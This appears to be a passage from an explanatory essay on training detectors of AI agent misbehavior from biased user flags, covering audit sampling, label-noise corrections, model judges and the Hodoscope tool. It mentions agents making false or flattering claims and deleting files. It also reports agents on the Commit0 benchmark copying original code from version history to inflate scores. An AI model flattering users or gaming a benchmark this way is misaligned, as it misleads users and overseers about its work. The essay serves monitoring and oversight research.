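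The accusations have too many problems to be used directly as training data for a detector. Most come from software developers, so they include many examples of deleted files and false claims about code, but few of misbehavior in health care or education. Some professional users can't post at all because of confidentiality. A screenshot may also leave out the instruction that would explain the agent's behavior, whereas a deployed detector would usually read the whole record.

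The rejected posts can't serve as examples of good behavior either. A post about a real lie gets a low score if the user didn't save a transcript. A detector trained to separate the 895 accepted posts from the other 182,525 would partly learn to recognize well-documented accusations rather than misbehavior. Conversations that nobody posted can also contain misbehavior, as unflagged ones can.

A team could get more from these posts by treating each one as a lead. It could ask the user for the full log, look for an innocent explanation and try to reproduce the behavior before assigning a label. This would yield far fewer than 698 examples, but the team could also record similar runs in which the agent behaved properly. These would give the detector innocent examples from the same kind of task, which the public accusations don't provide.

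## What a small set of checked labels can repair

A careful review can settle whether a flag or accusation was correct, but it covers only the cases that someone chose to review. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the same difficulty in bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists social media moderation among the fields with this problem.

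D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives an example from a small-loans company. Repayment records showed whether a model would have been right to refuse a loan that a human officer had granted, but there were no such records for loans that the officer had refused and the model would have granted. Similarly, a team that reviews only flagged conversations can check a detector's alarms on those conversations but not on the rest.

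The missing labels can make a detector look far better than it is. Suppose a detector catches every noticeable offense in the patterned example but none of the flattering falsehoods. It catches 38 of the 40 cases that reviewers confirmed from flags, so its recall appears to be 95% when it is actually 50%. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces this error, called verification bias, to a 1983 paper on medical tests. Doctors often measured a test's accuracy only in patients selected for a definitive diagnosis.

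### How reviews steer later reviews

If the team trains a detector on its confirmed flags and then reviews whatever it ranks highest, the gap can widen. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyzes a simple case with one police officer and two districts. Each day, the officer picks a district at random, with probabilities proportional to the crimes recorded there so far, and records any crime the officer finds. If 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other turn up a crime, the second district's share of visits approaches 100% over time. If the rates are equal, the split settles at a random value whose distribution depends on the starting records.

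Including crimes that residents report weakens the loop but doesn't remove it. If reports and patrols carry equal weight, the first district's share of visits settles at 46.4%, slightly below its 47.6% share of crime. But this calculation assumes that residents report crime at its true rate in both districts. This assumption fails for user flags, since users in the patterned example flag 76% of noticeable offenses and 4% of flattering falsehoods.

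Ensign and colleagues propose giving less weight to crimes found where the officer often goes. If the officer visits one district 90% of the time, a crime found there counts as 1/0.9, or about 1.1 crimes, and a crime found in the other district counts as 10. In simulations based on drug use in Oakland, this correction brought patrols close to the correct split.

Weighting the checked labels cannot correct for kinds of conversation that reviewers never check. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) warn in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections for biased samples often fail when past decisions determined which labels exist. To use such weights, a team has to give every unflagged conversation some chance of review.

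### What a random sample costs

The simplest way to estimate how many cases the flags missed is to review a random sample of the unflagged conversations. In the worked example, 60 of the 9,762 unflagged conversations contain misbehavior, so a sample of 1,000 would find about six cases. Each sampled conversation represents 9.76 unflagged ones, which gives an estimate of 59 missed cases. Because this estimate is based on only six cases, its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 21 to 127. At ten minutes per conversation, the review takes 167 hours.

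If 1,000 random unflagged conversations contain no misbehavior, that is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with up to 29 missed cases. When a share r of unflagged conversations contains misbehavior, the chance that a sample of 1,000 contains none is about (1 − r)^1000, which falls to 5% when r is 0.3%. In general, the upper limit on r after n reviews without a case is about 3/n.

Smaller audits work for more common categories. *Not in My Backyard* (2025), which describes a planned monitor of public attitudes toward homelessness, proposes auditing about 200 posts at a time for a category that makes up 5% of them, which yields about ten examples. The paper also proposes a new audit whenever the model, the prompt or the categories change. But a sample of 200 of the unflagged conversations would contain only about one case of misbehavior on average, and 29% of such samples would contain none.

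### Sampling suspicious conversations more heavily

A team can find more cases with the same number of reviews if it samples some groups more heavily and records the sampling probabilities. Suppose an existing detector picks out 500 unflagged conversations as suspicious, and these contain 40 of the 60 missed cases. The other 9,262 unflagged conversations contain the remaining 20. The table compares three ways to spend 1,000 reviews.

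| Reviews | Cases found, on average | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 6 | 23 |
| 250 suspicious, 750 others | 22 | 16 |
| 500 suspicious, 500 others | 41 | 19 |

In the second design, each case found in the suspicious group counts as 2 cases, and each case found among the others counts as 12.35. The expected estimate is 20 × 2 + 1.62 × 12.35, or 60 missed cases. Without these weights, the team would apply the sample's 2.2% rate to all unflagged conversations and estimate 211. A simple random sample would need about 1,800 reviews to match this design's precision. The third design finds the most cases to train on, but its estimate is less precise.

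The weighted estimate is unbiased even if the detector's scores are useless. If the suspicious group contained none of the 60 cases, the second design's standard error would rise to 26, only slightly higher than with simple random sampling.

How reviews are divided between groups also matters. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, estimated how often OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered exam questions correctly, after grouping the answers by the model's stated confidence. With 200 answers reviewed, the estimate was typically off by 4.6 percentage points when every group got the same number of reviews and by 2.5 points when larger groups got proportionally more. A simple random sample would have been off by about 2.8 points, so equal allocation was worse than not grouping at all.

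### Estimating error rates to correct the training

The corrected losses for random errors require the users' miss rate and false alarm rate, which a team can estimate from checked labels. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, call their version the gold loss correction. Applied to flags, it has three steps:

1. Train a model on the unchecked conversations to predict flags.
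2. Average its predicted chance of a flag over the checked cases of misbehavior, which estimates one minus the miss rate. The average over the checked innocent cases estimates the false alarm rate.
3. Train the detector with the corrected loss on unchecked conversations and the ordinary loss on checked ones.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested this on film reviews labeled positive or negative. They varied the share of unchecked labels they flipped from 0% to 100% and averaged the test error across those levels.

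| Share of labels checked | Checked labels only | All labels, no correction | Gold loss correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36.9% | 49.2% | 25.2% |
| 10% | 26.2% | 47.8% | 22.0% |
| 25% | 22.2% | 39.4% | 18.5% |

These gains are large partly because the test includes noise levels at which most labels are reversed, and nobody could recognize the reversal without some checked labels. When the researchers instead replaced labels with random ones, checking 5% of them reduced the average error only from 26.7% to 25.0%.

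The second step assumes that once a conversation's content is known, its true label doesn't help predict whether a user flagged it. This fails if users flag false claims because of something they know that isn't in the transcript. The checked cases also have to be representative. A team that reviewed all 238 flags and 1,000 unflagged conversations would have about 46 confirmed cases, of which only six were unflagged. Without weights to correct for reviewing a larger share of the flagged conversations, it would estimate the miss rate at 13% instead of 60%. Weighting would make the estimate about right, but uncertainty about the missed cases would leave a range of roughly 35% to 76%.

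Even exact average rates wouldn't fix the ranking in the patterned example, where correct refusals still ranked above flattering falsehoods after the correction. The team would need separate rates for each kind of conversation, but the 1,000 random reviews would find only about five unflagged falsehoods.

### Searching for wrong labels

Reviewers find more errors for the same amount of checking if they know which labels are probably wrong. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) proposes a way to find those labels without any checked ones. A team trains a model on part of the data and uses it to predict the labels of the rest, then repeats this with different parts held out until every case has a prediction. For each label, the team computes the model's average confidence in that label over the cases that carry it. The method lists a case as a likely error if the model's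 confidence in the label the case doesn't carry is above that label's average.

Northcutt and colleagues assume that errors depend only on the true label, which isn't so in the patterned example. Suppose the model there predicts the flag rate of each kind of conversation exactly. Its average confidence, which the method uses as a cutoff, is 33.2% for "flagged" and 98.4% for "not flagged". The method then lists 52 labels, all of them real errors: the 12 unflagged noticeable offenses and the 40 false flags on ordinary innocent conversations. It misses the other 206 errors, which are the 158 false flags on correct refusals and the 48 unflagged falsehoods. Refusals have a 31.6% chance of a flag, just below the 33.2% cutoff. A real model's predictions would vary, and the method would wrongly list any unflagged refusals above the cutoff as missed misbehavior.

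Models can also learn to predict wrong labels. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, audited 400,000 scanned documents sorted into 16 types and found about 10.5% of the labels wrong. The best published model's predictions match 98.8% of the test labels. If 10.5% of those labels are wrong, the model must predict about nine out of ten of the wrong ones. Duplicates make this easier, since 35% of test documents have a near-copy in the training set. A search for labels that the model disagrees with can't find the wrong labels it predicts.

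### Correcting a model judge's estimate

Checked labels can also correct a base rate estimated by a model judge. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, has the judge label every conversation and measures its average error on a random checked sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the estimate as

base rate = share the judge marks − average of (judge's label − checked label),

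with misbehavior as 1 and innocence as 0. Suppose the judge catches 80% of misbehavior with a 5% false alarm rate. It marks 575 of the 10,000 conversations, or 5.75%. In a random sample of 1,000, it makes about 49.5 false accusations and misses 2 cases, so it overstates the rate by 4.75 points. Subtracting this gives 1%.

Unlike the loss corrections, the estimate is unbiased whatever pattern the judge's errors follow. But it corrects only the overall rate and doesn't identify which conversations the judge got wrong.

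The correction can also give a less precise estimate than using the checked labels alone. Here its standard error is 0.74 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for the 1,000 checked labels alone, because the number of false alarms varies more from sample to sample than the number of cases of misbehavior, which is rare. As a rough rule, this correction helps only if the judge's overall error rate is below the base rate. If the false alarm rate were 0.1%, the standard error would fall to 0.20 points. Later versions of the correction give less weight to an unhelpful judge, but with the original judge even the best weight would reduce the number of checked labels needed by at most about 10%.

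The reduction in checked labels is limited for more common outcomes too. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it assesses, no such correction can reduce the checked labels needed by more than half. Choi and colleagues paired eight models as judges of one another and corrected for each judge's error rates. This reduced the human labels needed in only 6 of 56 pairings on a text exam and in none on an exam with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using its judgments would have required four times as many checked labels as ignoring them. GPT-5.5 was right 81% of the time, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been nearly as accurate as Claude Sonnet 5.

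Correction is more valuable for avoiding false conclusions. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports about 3.7 million simulated trials in which there was no real difference. In these trials, tests using prediction-powered inference kept false positives at the intended rate, while tests on the judges' raw scores did not. The paper's software requires at least 15 checked items, but for misbehavior that occurs in 1% of items, a random sample of 15 would contain no cases 86% of the time.

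### A few good labels or many poor ones

A team with a fixed budget also has to decide how many careful reviews to buy. Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied this tradeoff in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, using yes-or-no language tasks. They priced a correct label at $1 and a weak label, written by a small language model, at $0.10. They trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, first on the weak labels and then on the correct ones.

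| Budget | Best share of weak labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

With a budget of $257, the best mix spends roughly half on weak labels and half on correct ones. At that budget, accuracy rose from 77% to 79% when the examples to receive correct labels were chosen based on how unsure the model was after the first stage. Larger models needed fewer correct labels, so weak labels may matter less for current models than they did here.

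The budgets don't carry over directly to rare misbehavior. Mallen and Belrose drew their examples from a pool with equal numbers of each answer, so 257 correct labels included about 128 positives. At a base rate of 1%, 257 random reviews would include two or three positives. The small model had also learned from 8,000 correct labels outside the budget, so its mistakes may be milder than those in user flags.

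### Finding misbehavior that nobody has described

Random reviews can turn up an unfamiliar kind of misbehavior, but slowly. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, present a tool that directs reviewers to unusual behavior without any misbehavior labels. It compares groups of agent runs, such as different models on the same tasks. A language model summarizes each action and leaves out details of the particular project, and the tool places similar summaries close together on a map. For each group g, it then computes

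difference at a point = density of g's actions − average density of the other groups' actions.

Reviewers look first where this difference is large and decide whether the behavior is wrong. On Commit0, a benchmark where agents rewrite deleted code, reviewers found that some agents were copying the original code from the project's version history. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each.

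In Commit0, reviewers following the tool's order would reach a confirmed case at the first action on average, compared with the sixth in random order. In two tests with known exploits, they would on average reach one at the fourth action instead of the 91st, and at the third instead of the 29th. A model judge might not have helped. Claude Opus 4.6 called a similar use of version history "a routine investigation step" until the researchers showed it a report of the problem.

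Adding six examples found with the tool to a judge's instructions raised GPT-4o-mini's AUC for reward hacking from 0.62 to 0.68 but lowered GPT-5.4-mini's from 0.97 to 0.93. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the examples may have led the stronger model to focus too narrowly on particular hacks.

The tool works poorly when misbehavior is very rare or equally common in every group. If all the chatbots in a comparison flatter users equally, flattery won't stand out. The cases it finds are not a random sample, so a team still needs to review randomly chosen cases to estimate how common the behavior is.

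### Reviewers who share the users' blind spots

All of these repairs depend on the reviewers' verdicts being correct. Suppose reviewers recognize every noticeable offense but only a quarter of the flattering falsehoods. Of the 60 missed cases in the patterned example, they would recognize the 12 offenses and 12 of the 48 falsehoods. A random audit would then estimate 24 missed cases on average instead of 60, and a larger audit would only make that wrong estimate more precise. Prediction-powered inference would shift a model judge's estimate toward the same wrong number, even if the judge had labeled the falsehoods correctly.

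Reviewers who agree with each other may still share a bias. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested a method that uses consistent expert decisions as additional labels. In simulations where labels existed only for cases that experts had selected, the method outperformed the alternatives except when the experts shared a bias and the method treated their biased decisions as correct.

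*The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* argues that observational data alone can't distinguish biased labels from real differences, and that detecting the bias may take a dedicated experiment. A team building a misbehavior detector could plant known falsehoods in the review queue and count how many the reviewers catch. This would measure the reviewers' miss rate, but only for the kinds of falsehood the team thought to plant.
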